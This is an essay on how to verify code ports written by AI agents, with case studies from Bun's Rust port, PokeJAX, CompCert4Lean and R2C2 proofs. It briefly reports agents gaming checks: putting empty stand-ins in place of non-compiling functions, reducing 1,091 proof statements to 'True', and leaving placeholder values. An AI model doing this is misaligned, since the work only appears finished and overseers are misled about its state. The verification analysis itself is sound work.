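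MJX and the port also use the same method for calculating contact forces. If that method is unreliable in 32-bit arithmetic, both programs may produce similar errors, which comparing them won't reveal.

Running the trained policies in Gymnasium would fill this gap and take little compute. Twenty policies playing 100 episodes each would need two million steps. These would take about 45 seconds at the speed the team measured for Gymnasium, plus the time to run the neural networks.

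### Parts missing from the port

Karten and colleagues don't list the edge-case modules that PokeJAX leaves out. The 100 battles matched exactly, so they either never reached the missing rules or reached them without changing the output.

Missing code is easy to overlook. The agent writes component tests for each module it translates, so an untranslated module has no tests. Measuring coverage of the port doesn't reveal the gap either. If the reference has 100 rules and the port has 95, tests that run all 95 give 100% coverage. Only coverage of the reference would show that five rules never ran.

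A few missing rules may be harmless in ordinary battles, but training can steer policies towards whatever those rules would have prevented, as it can towards other rare errors.

The port could protect against this by flagging any battle that reaches a missing rule. A JAX program can't easily stop one battle out of 65,000 running together, but it can set a flag in that battle's state and let the training code discard the result. Counting the flags would also show how much the missing rules matter.

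Sometimes a function exists but does nothing useful. When Sumner told the agents to make every part of Bun's Rust version compile, some of them put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, often with long comments justifying the workaround. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

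### Inputs nobody tried

A harness normally chooses from the legal actions, so its comparisons reveal little about how programs handle illegal ones, which can differ greatly. Showdown rejects an unavailable choice and requests another. The pkmn engine leaves the checking to its caller, which is reasonable for a fast engine, but according to its documentation an illegal choice may corrupt the battle's state or crash the program.

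In a JAX port, an illegal action may produce a plausible result instead of an error. Suppose a player with four cards tries to play a sixth. The Python reference stops with an error because its list has only four items. The JAX port stores the hand in a longer array with −1 in every unused place, so it reads −1. JAX, like Python, counts negative positions from the end, so if the port then looks up card −1 in the table of all cards, it gets the last card in the table, and the player plays a card they never had.

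Training code normally prevents illegal actions, but a mistake in it could let one through. The Python version would then raise an error, and somebody would see it and fix the training code. In the port, training would continue, and the policy might learn to play the extra card.

Comparing a port with the original can also miss faults that only matter in long runs. Suppose a port fails to release 100 bytes of memory after each episode. A test of 100 episodes leaks 10 kilobytes, too little to notice, but a training run of 100 million episodes leaks 10 gigabytes and may crash.

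### Properties nobody compared

Two programs can produce identical outputs at every step and still differ in memory use, speed, security and how easy they are to maintain.

Sumner reports that in the last Zig version of Bun, every call to the bundler, which combines a project's files, permanently left about 3 megabytes in memory. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the process held 6,745 megabytes, against 609 in the Rust version. Comparing the bundled files would not have shown this difference. Memory use changed in ordinary applications too. According to Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1, an idle web application built with Next.js held 1,303 megabytes under the last Zig version and 222 under the first Rust release.

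A single figure for steps per second leaves out startup time. PokeJAX takes about 45 seconds to compile before its first step, which hardly matters in a half-hour training run but is a nuisance for someone who restarts the program every few minutes to debug it.

Security problems can also leave the output unchanged. In one case, an agent working on Bun wrote Rust code that called a system library to close a pipe, a channel to another program. The library finishes closing the pipe slightly later, but the Rust code released the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time. Such an error may have no visible effect until another part of the program reuses the memory, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it.

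The code compiled and looked plausible. A second agent, which saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong, caught the error before the merge. The team has since completed 11 rounds of security review and addressed the findings. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must ensure some of the memory safety that the compiler would otherwise enforce.

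Readability affects who can fix later bugs. Sumner kept the Rust version close to the Zig, function by function, so that people who knew the old code could understand the new code. PokeJAX is structured so differently from Showdown that someone who knows Showdown's code would have much more to learn.

### A different program from the one people run

The tested version of a port may not be the one people use. The Game Boy emulator's fast path for training repeats an action for several frames and draws only the last one. Karten and colleagues report that this saves about 60% of the time per step at 24 frames per action. A harness that compares the picture in every frame must draw every frame, so it never runs the fast path. Their sample failure report covers every frame, which suggests that their harness worked this way. If skipping the drawing also skipped a timer update, the comparison could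 miss the error.

JAX ports have a similar gap between one environment and a large batch. JAX's conditional instruction runs only the branch it needs for a single battle, but for a batch it runs both branches and keeps the appropriate results. A tester who compares one battle at a time is therefore testing somewhat different compiled code from the code used for training.

### Bun's 19 regressions

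Sumner's port of Bun, merged on 14 May 2026, shows several of these gaps. It was checked with a test suite with expected answers rather than a rollout comparison. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked with either version and, as Willison (2026) notes, could serve as a conformance suite.

Sumner gives the size of the suite on three platforms:

| Platform | Individual checks | Tests |
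|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 1,386,826 | 60,624 |
| macOS | 1,259,953 | 58,850 |
| Windows | 1,007,544 | 57,337 |

Everything passed before the merge. Claude Code began using the new version in June, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August. By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions, most of which came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains four of them.

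**A side effect inside an assertion.** An assertion checks that something is true and stops the program if it isn't. One line in Bun's development server added a file to a list and also checked its position there. In simplified form:

```
Zig:   assert(add_to_list(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_to_list(file) == expected)
```

Zig runs the expression in every build, but Rust removes the whole line from release builds, which are the optimised versions users get. Those builds therefore never added the file to the list, and some React projects failed when the server tried to update a page after an edit.

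A step-by-step comparison would have caught this bug if it had used the release build and edited a file in such a project. With a debug build, it would have missed the bug however many episodes it ran, because the debug build worked correctly.

UTF-16 text normally uses two bytes per character and may begin with a two-byte mark. If an odd number of bytes followed the mark, the Zig code ignored the last one. The Rust code used a library function that does not accept such data, so the whole program stopped.

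A comparison would have caught this bug on the first file that began with a particular two-byte mark and had an odd length, but random bytes rarely produce such a file. About one random file in 65,536 begins with the mark, and only half of those have an odd length. A tester would need about 393,000 random files for a 95% chance of finding the bug. If every file began with the mark and had a random length, five files would give a 97% chance.

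**A lowered size limit.** Bun stores long file names in a list, with extra blocks for names that don't fit. Each block in the Zig version held 2,048 names. The agent wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one, and the temporary value stayed. The published limits fit a list with room for 8,192 names and 4,095 extra blocks:

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names in Zig

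8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names in Rust

The agent had also copied a mistake from the Zig code, which went one place past the end of the table of blocks. The old program would have triggered it only after 8.4 million names, but the port triggered it 31 times sooner, in real projects. Rust stopped the program, while the Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end of the table.

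A step-by-step comparison would have caught the lower limit only in a project that large. Searching the port for comments about temporary values would have been much easier.

Bun uses short markers such as `<r>` in its messages to control colour. The Zig version converted the markers before inserting values such as package names, but the Rust version inserted the values first, so the conversion also processed the values. In the interactive update command, the characters that ended a package's hyperlink interfered with the marker after it, and the package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

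Comparing the exact terminal output would have caught this the first time that command listed a package, but comparing only the installed versions would have missed it.

A step-by-step comparison could have caught all four, given the right build, inputs and outputs. It would have saved people from writing the expected answers, but somebody would still have had to think of testing with an odd-length file or an enormous project.

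In *The Pulse*, Gergely advises anyone attempting a similar port to have a test suite so robust that "when the test suite passes, you know it works". Bun's suite is unusually large, but it missed 19 regressions. That is few for so big a change, though the count includes only the regressions that somebody had found.

### When the port should disagree

Sumner also counts 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version of Bun but not in the Rust version. They range from crashes and memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. Some disappeared because Rust releases memory automatically, and others because the team kept working on the code. If the team had required the two versions to match in every respect, it would have had to keep all 128 bugs.

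One of Bun's own tests failed because the Rust port had improved. The test gave a parser a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected it to run short of stack space, the memory that nested function calls use, and report an error. The port used less stack space and read the whole file.

Prisma, which runs its customers' applications on Bun, tested the two versions hoping they would differ. It ran the same script in both to reproduce a memory leak. The old version passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new one peaked at about 118 mebibytes in a run of 4,096 repetitions. The old version's pool of database connections also reliably froze after the system paused and restored an application, while the new version's pool recovered.

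A team can keep the benefits of a strict comparison by first copying the original faithfully and improving the port afterwards. Each improvement then needs either a listed exception in the harness or the same change in the reference, like pkmn's patches to Showdown. Exceptions should be narrow. A harness that skips every case in which the original crashes, for instance, will miss any new bugs the port has in those cases.

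### Seven scenarios and four nights of tests

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript without a test suite like Bun's. Anthropic reports that Claude agents produced 165,000 lines over a weekend. Krieger ran the whole migration three times. After each of the first two attempts, he discarded the code and improved the instructions.

Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios in both programs and compared the results. Krieger treated any change in behaviour as a bug. A separate agent worked on fixing each failing scenario, and the process repeated until all seven passed. A final check compared every command's output with the original's.

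Seven scenarios are very few. Even if they had been a random sample of what users do, seven passes on finished code would show with 95% confidence only that the port behaves differently from the original in fewer than 35% of uses. Even that limit doesn't apply here, because the scenarios weren't a random sample and the agents had repaired the code until those same seven passed. Checking every command tests more of the program, but a command with ten on-off options has 1,024 combinations, and one run covers one of them.

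Krieger then had Claude design its own tests for the complete program, run them overnight and fix whatever failed. Over four consecutive nights, this found more small faults that, according to Anthropic, no list of scenarios would have predicted. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, or whether the tests took their expected answers from the Python program. If Claude decided the right answers itself, some of the "faults" may have been behaviour the port had copied correctly.

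## Methods that can establish more than sampled agreement

Claude's overnight tests found new faults in Krieger's port because Claude searched for inputs that would break it, while the seven scenarios only repeated ordinary use. Anyone testing a port can search this way. They can also check every possible input for small parts of a program, and for some programs an agent can now prove that the port never diverges from the original.

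### Searching for divergences

In a directed search, the tester compares the same two programs in the same way, but picks episodes that are likely to expose a bug. Any divergence disproves claim 4 and gives the agent something to repair. A search that finds no divergence is reassuring, but bounding the rate of divergence (claim 2) still requires a separate random sample.

The search that takes the least compute works through a list. If each battle uses 20 of PokeJAX's 1,370 moves at random, covering every move takes about 530 battles on average, but 69 scripted battles can cover them all. The tester could also try every ordered pair of moves, since many bugs appear only when two moves interact. There are about 1.9 million pairs, and the original server would run them all in 15 minutes at ten turns per pair. For moves with a rare side effect, the tester also has to choose the random draws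 that trigger it.

Testers can also start episodes from rare states. In the earlier example of a game with four buttons, random play almost never left the first room. A tester who saves the game just past the door and loads that state into both programs can start every episode in the second room. This requires translating states between the programs, as a resynchronised comparison does. The tester also has to avoid states that no real game could reach, because a difference there wouldn't matter.

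Coverage-guided fuzzing finds such states automatically. The fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program do something new, then tries small changes to it. For an environment, an input is a seed and a list of actions. Suppose leaving the room takes ten presses of "right", and the fuzzer counts each new position as something new. It needs about four tries to find each press, or 40 in all, while guessing all ten at once would take about a million. With a JAX port, the fuzzer should measure coverage of the original program's code.

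Bun's team has run this kind of fuzzer around the clock since the port, on every parser in the program, including those for JavaScript, CSS and Markdown. Sumner reports that by July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and had led to around 15 pull requests (proposed code changes). Claude writes the fixes and people review them.

Sumner doesn't mention comparing the results with the Zig version. Without a reference, a fuzzer mainly detects crashes and hangs, so a parser that silently misreads a file would pass. It is also unclear how many of the 15 bugs came from the port and how many the agents had copied from the Zig code. Running the last Zig version on the same inputs would help with both problems but roughly double the computation.

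A tester could also train a policy to make the two programs disagree. For HalfCheetah, the reward could be the size of the difference after one resynchronised step. The policy would probably soon learn to hold a foot right at the point of touching the ground, where rounding decides whether contact occurs. To discourage this, the tester could subtract from the reward the difference between the original and a copy with slightly changed starting values. Ten million steps would take the original simulator under four minutes, plus the time for the neural network.

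This works less well for a card game that has to match exactly. Almost every episode would earn a reward of zero, so the policy would have little to learn from. Rewarding the policy for reaching rarely used lines of the original program makes more sense.

### Fuzzing translated GPU code

*Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) tested AI translations of scientific code from CUDA, the language for Nvidia's GPUs, to OpenMP, which also runs on other hardware. The study used 16 programs and three fairly small language models (about 7 to 13 billion parameters) trained for this task.

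Kaizen first makes 15 kinds of change to the source program that shouldn't affect its results, such as adding an unused variable, renaming a variable or inserting a misleading comment. It runs the developers' tests on each variant to confirm that the variant still works. A model then translates the variant's kernels, the functions that run on the GPU. Kaizen puts each translated kernel into a human-written OpenMP program, so any failure must come from the kernel.

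It then fuzzes the inputs, varying the problem size, the numerical settings and the data. A translation counts as correct only if it passes on every input, within the tolerance the program's developers chose. Testing the 1,583 variants took 3,958 CPU-hours, or about 2.5 hours each.

The results varied widely between programs. One model translated all 61 variants of a program for vector cross products correctly. For a simulation of neurons, all 393 of its translations compiled, but none was correct. In one of these, the model removed two unused variables that Kaizen had added and also the line next to them, which counts down the time a neuron must rest after firing. This translation passed with three inputs from the developers but failed with a fuzzed input that had 1,280 neurons and one time step.

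In another program, a translated loop ran once for each of 128 GPU threads instead of once for each of 768 columns, leaving the last 640 columns empty. Any test with 128 columns or fewer would have passed.

For three programs, including the neuron simulation, the original CUDA code also failed on some fuzzed inputs that the translations passed. If those inputs counted against the translations, some of the zero scores may be partly due to bugs in the originals. The scores are also weak evidence about current coding agents, which are far more capable than these models.

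Changing the source program tests the model that translates it more than it tests any one translation. A model that has memorised a well-known program may mistranslate an altered version. Someone with a single finished port will learn more by fuzzing its inputs.

### Checking every input

Some components have so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. The Game Boy's add-with-carry instruction takes two bytes and a carry bit, so it has 256 × 256 × 2 = 131,072 possible inputs. Running every case in both emulators and comparing the resulting byte and four flags takes seconds.

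Suppose the port adds the carry to the second byte first, keeps only eight bits, and then adds the first byte. If the second byte is 255 and the carry is 1, the first sum wraps round to 0. The final byte is still right, but the carry flag is 0 when it should be 1. This happens for one input in 512, so testing 100 random inputs has an 82% chance of missing the error, while testing all 131,072 inputs is certain to find it.

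If every case agrees, claim 4 holds for this instruction, as long as its result depends only on the inputs tested. If the port's version also reads some leftover variable, the test covers only the values that variable had during the run. The tester has to read the code to rule this out.

The number of cases grows quickly with the size of the inputs. Two 16-bit numbers have 4.3 billion combinations, which take 43 seconds to test at 100 million a second. At the same speed, testing every combination of two 32-bit numbers would take over 5,800 years.

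For larger inputs, the tester can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. A tool translates the two functions into a formula that is satisfied only by inputs on which their outputs differ. The solver may find such an input, show that none exists without trying every input in turn, or run out of time.

Loops are hard to handle because the formula has to be finite. The tool usually copies the loop body a fixed number of times, so the answer covers only inputs that need no more repetitions than that. For those inputs, the result is as good as trying every one.

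Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, compared two such tools, VERT and RustAssure, with their own, R2C2, which has agents write proofs. They used 519 small C programs that GPT-6-sol had translated into Rust. VERT combines random tests with a solver that follows loops for up to 14 repetitions. RustAssure runs both programs with symbols in place of numbers and compares the resulting expressions.

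| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |

VERT reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none was a real error. In 65 cases, VERT had supplied an impossible input, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32, it had required identical output where it should have allowed a difference, for example because the C standard doesn't specify a single result. In the other 23, VERT's preparation had changed the program. A solver searches every input it is allowed to use, so someone has to specify exactly which inputs are valid.

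One translation was wrong in a way that a bounded check can't detect. The C program stored string lengths in 32 bits, so it treated a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having three. The Rust version went through the whole string and stopped with an error.

### Proving that two programs always agree

A resynchronised comparison checks that one step from corresponding states leads to corresponding states, but only for the states reached during the test. Establishing claim 4 for a whole environment requires a proof that this holds for every pair of corresponding states and every action, that the programs start in corresponding states, and that they always give the same outputs. Computer scientists call such a correspondence a bisimulation.

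In the card game, the reference's list of cards in a hand corresponds to the port's array if the array starts with the same cards in the same order and has −1 in every later place. When a player with four cards plays the second one, the port has to move the third and fourth forward. If it only replaces the second with −1, the new states don't correspond and the proof fails. The proof treats the four cards as unknowns, so one argument covers every possible four-card hand.

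Software can check some of these conditions automatically. *CopilotVerifier*, the tool described in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), uses a solver to prove facts about single steps that together imply a bisimulation, so the solver never has to consider a whole run.

Translation validation, an approach from work on compilers, can prove that one particular translation is correct, even though nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly.

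R2C2 first compiles both programs to LLVM IR, a low-level language that C and Rust compilers share. An agent matches the arguments of the two functions, and a second agent writes the proof. Rocq, a proof assistant, then checks every step. The tool also checks that the agent hasn't added any assumptions, so nobody has to trust the agent.

In one example, a C version and a Rust version of a program look for duplicates in a list of numbers by copying the list, sorting the copy and comparing neighbouring numbers. The C version uses a position i that starts at 1, while the Rust version slides a window of two numbers along the list. The states correspond if the sorted copies are the same and the window starts at position i − 1. In each repetition, both versions compare the same two numbers, then either both stop or both move on by one. This argument works for lists of any length.

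R2C2 proves that the C program can do everything the Rust program can do. The reverse need not hold, because C leaves the results of some operations undefined and the Rust program may produce any result for them. A deterministic environment with a fixed seed and no undefined operations has only one possible behaviour, so the two programs must agree.

The average proof or counterexample took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91; the median cost was $1.09. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44. The C programs are short, averaging 13 lines, and the longest has 154.

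Of the 26 differences that R2C2 reported, three were real errors. One involved the very long string. In the other two, the translation stops the program when memory runs out, while the C version returns a null pointer, a difference many people would accept. The remaining 23 were false alarms, in which the C compiler had given a definite meaning to something the C standard leaves undefined. So GPT-6-sol had translated nearly all the programs correctly to begin with, and the proofs mainly established this for every valid input.

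Kim and colleagues also tried a larger program, a 312-line library for the image format QOI. R2C2 proved the translations of its reading and writing functions correct in 12.6 and 7.0 hours. At the average rate for the short programs, 312 lines would have taken about nine hours in total, so proof time seems to grow faster than program length.

### What a proof depends on

A proof is only as reliable as the descriptions and assumptions behind it. For R2C2, these include Rocq's core, the formal description of LLVM IR and the descriptions of library functions. Extending the result to the finished Rust program also requires trusting the compilers. The proof covers only the inputs that people chose to count as valid. If they required a list to have at least one item, the proof doesn't cover the empty list.

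The statement being proved can also be wrong. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directed agents that ported CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to another proof assistant, Lean. Porting the original's roughly 149,000 lines took about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and the statements to be proved. The code compiled, but an audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 of the statements to "True", which is trivial to prove.

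After repairs, the agents proved all 4,908 required statements, so the new compiler has its own proof that it preserves the meaning of C programs. That proof doesn't imply claim 4, because two correct compilers can produce different code. Wang and colleagues have no proof that the new compiler matches the original. They rely instead on audits and comparisons, including 18,807 programs for which both compilers produced identical intermediate code at all nine stages compared.

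De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean, got the converted code to pass zlib's test suite, and then proved it correct for every input. A correct compressor doesn't have to produce the same bytes as the original, so a proof of correctness alone doesn't show that the two programs' outputs match.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* defines what counts as a correct translation from Rocq to Lean once, rather than separately for each statement, then automatically checks the translations of all 1,276 statements in a textbook against that definition. The work took about two days of human effort.

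In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and proved that it met its specifications. One program put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys, yet every proof passed. The error showed up when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an established implementation, and the first encrypted packet failed.

### Whether formal guarantees are still intractable

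In March, Karten and colleagues wrote that formal guarantees such as bisimulation "would require reasoning about all reachable states, which is intractable" for their environments. As the card example shows, a proof can reason about all states without visiting them one by one. The first version of CompCert included such a proof for a compiler, which has infinitely many possible inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, that version took about three person-years.

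The main obstacle to formal proof was labour, and agents have greatly reduced it. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude agents working in parallel on proofs about xv6, a small operating system. How much this helps depends on the environment.

The C original of Pong has 225 lines and the Rust port has 235, so both are shorter than the QOI library. Proving that they agree after one step of the game, starting from any pair of corresponding states, looks feasible in a day or so with a tool like R2C2, perhaps after adding descriptions of a few library functions. The JAX port, which gives the large speedup, would also need a formal description of JAX.

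For the Game Boy emulator, the tester can check many instructions exhaustively. Timing and the display are harder to check, and the port is 2,511 lines long. Tools already exist for translating Rust into a form that can be used in Lean proofs. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used them on production cryptographic code. A proof that the port matches the original would still need a formal description of the original emulator, which is written partly in Python.

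For PokeJAX, a proof that the port matches the original would have to exclude every battle that can reach the rules missing from the port. It would also need formal descriptions of TypeScript and JAX, which none of these projects provides. R2C2 costs an average of about 22 cents per line of C. Even at that rate, the server's 100,000 lines would cost $22,000, compared with about $6 for the port itself. A proof for the card game would need formal descriptions of Python and JAX, and would have to cover a reference program of nearly 30,000 lines.

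For HalfCheetah, rounding rules out a proof of exact agreement. Someone might prove a limit on the difference after one step in mid-air, but proving a useful limit for a whole episode still looks infeasible because of ground contact and growing errors.

Speed and ease of proof can also conflict. *Vero* (2026) examined five cases in which agents had to prove that a program met its specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications when they could write their own version, but only 201 for the given program. In one case, they replaced a 409-line algorithm for assigning tasks with 164 lines that try every possible order, which means 3.6 million orders for ten tasks. An agent porting a program for speed can't switch to a slower algorithm to make the proof easier.

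A proof can no longer be called "intractable" for Pong in Rust or for single processor instructions. The word is still fair for HalfCheetah over full episodes. For the two large games, a proof would at the least take far more work than the port.

### Comparing the programs in use

A team can also run the reference on a share of the real jobs after the port goes into service. Both programs run each of these jobs, the user gets the port's result, and the harness logs any difference. Ladybird had a similar option to run both JavaScript compilers on every script.

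For PokeJAX, the training program could save the seeds and actions from a random sample of battles, and the original server could replay them. As before, this requires matched random draws. Karten and colleagues describe a 15-minute training run at 145,000 steps per second. In that time, one copy of the server could replay about 378,000 battles of 50 steps each, or about one in seven of the battles in the run.

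If every replayed battle matched, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 126,000 battles in that run had diverged. This is claim 2 for exactly the battles the policy trained on, at every stage of its training. The bound holds even if the battles aren't independent, because the replayed battles are a random sample from a fixed set. It might not hold for the next run, where the policy might play differently.

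The drawback is that the comparison finds a fault only after it has happened, and in software for the public, somebody may already have received a wrong result by then. If one battle in 30,000 diverges and one in seven is replayed, the comparison would take about 70 seconds on average to find the first divergence. If only one in a hundred is replayed, the average wait would be longer than the whole run.

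Some programs can't run twice on the same job because they would, for example, send a customer two emails or charge a credit card twice. For these programs, the harness has to record the responses the port receives from external systems and replay them to the reference.

Using a port without comparing its results to the original's provides weaker evidence. Sumner reports that when Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun, it started 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This makes frequent, serious faults unlikely in the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but people wouldn't have noticed a slightly wrong result that looked plausible.
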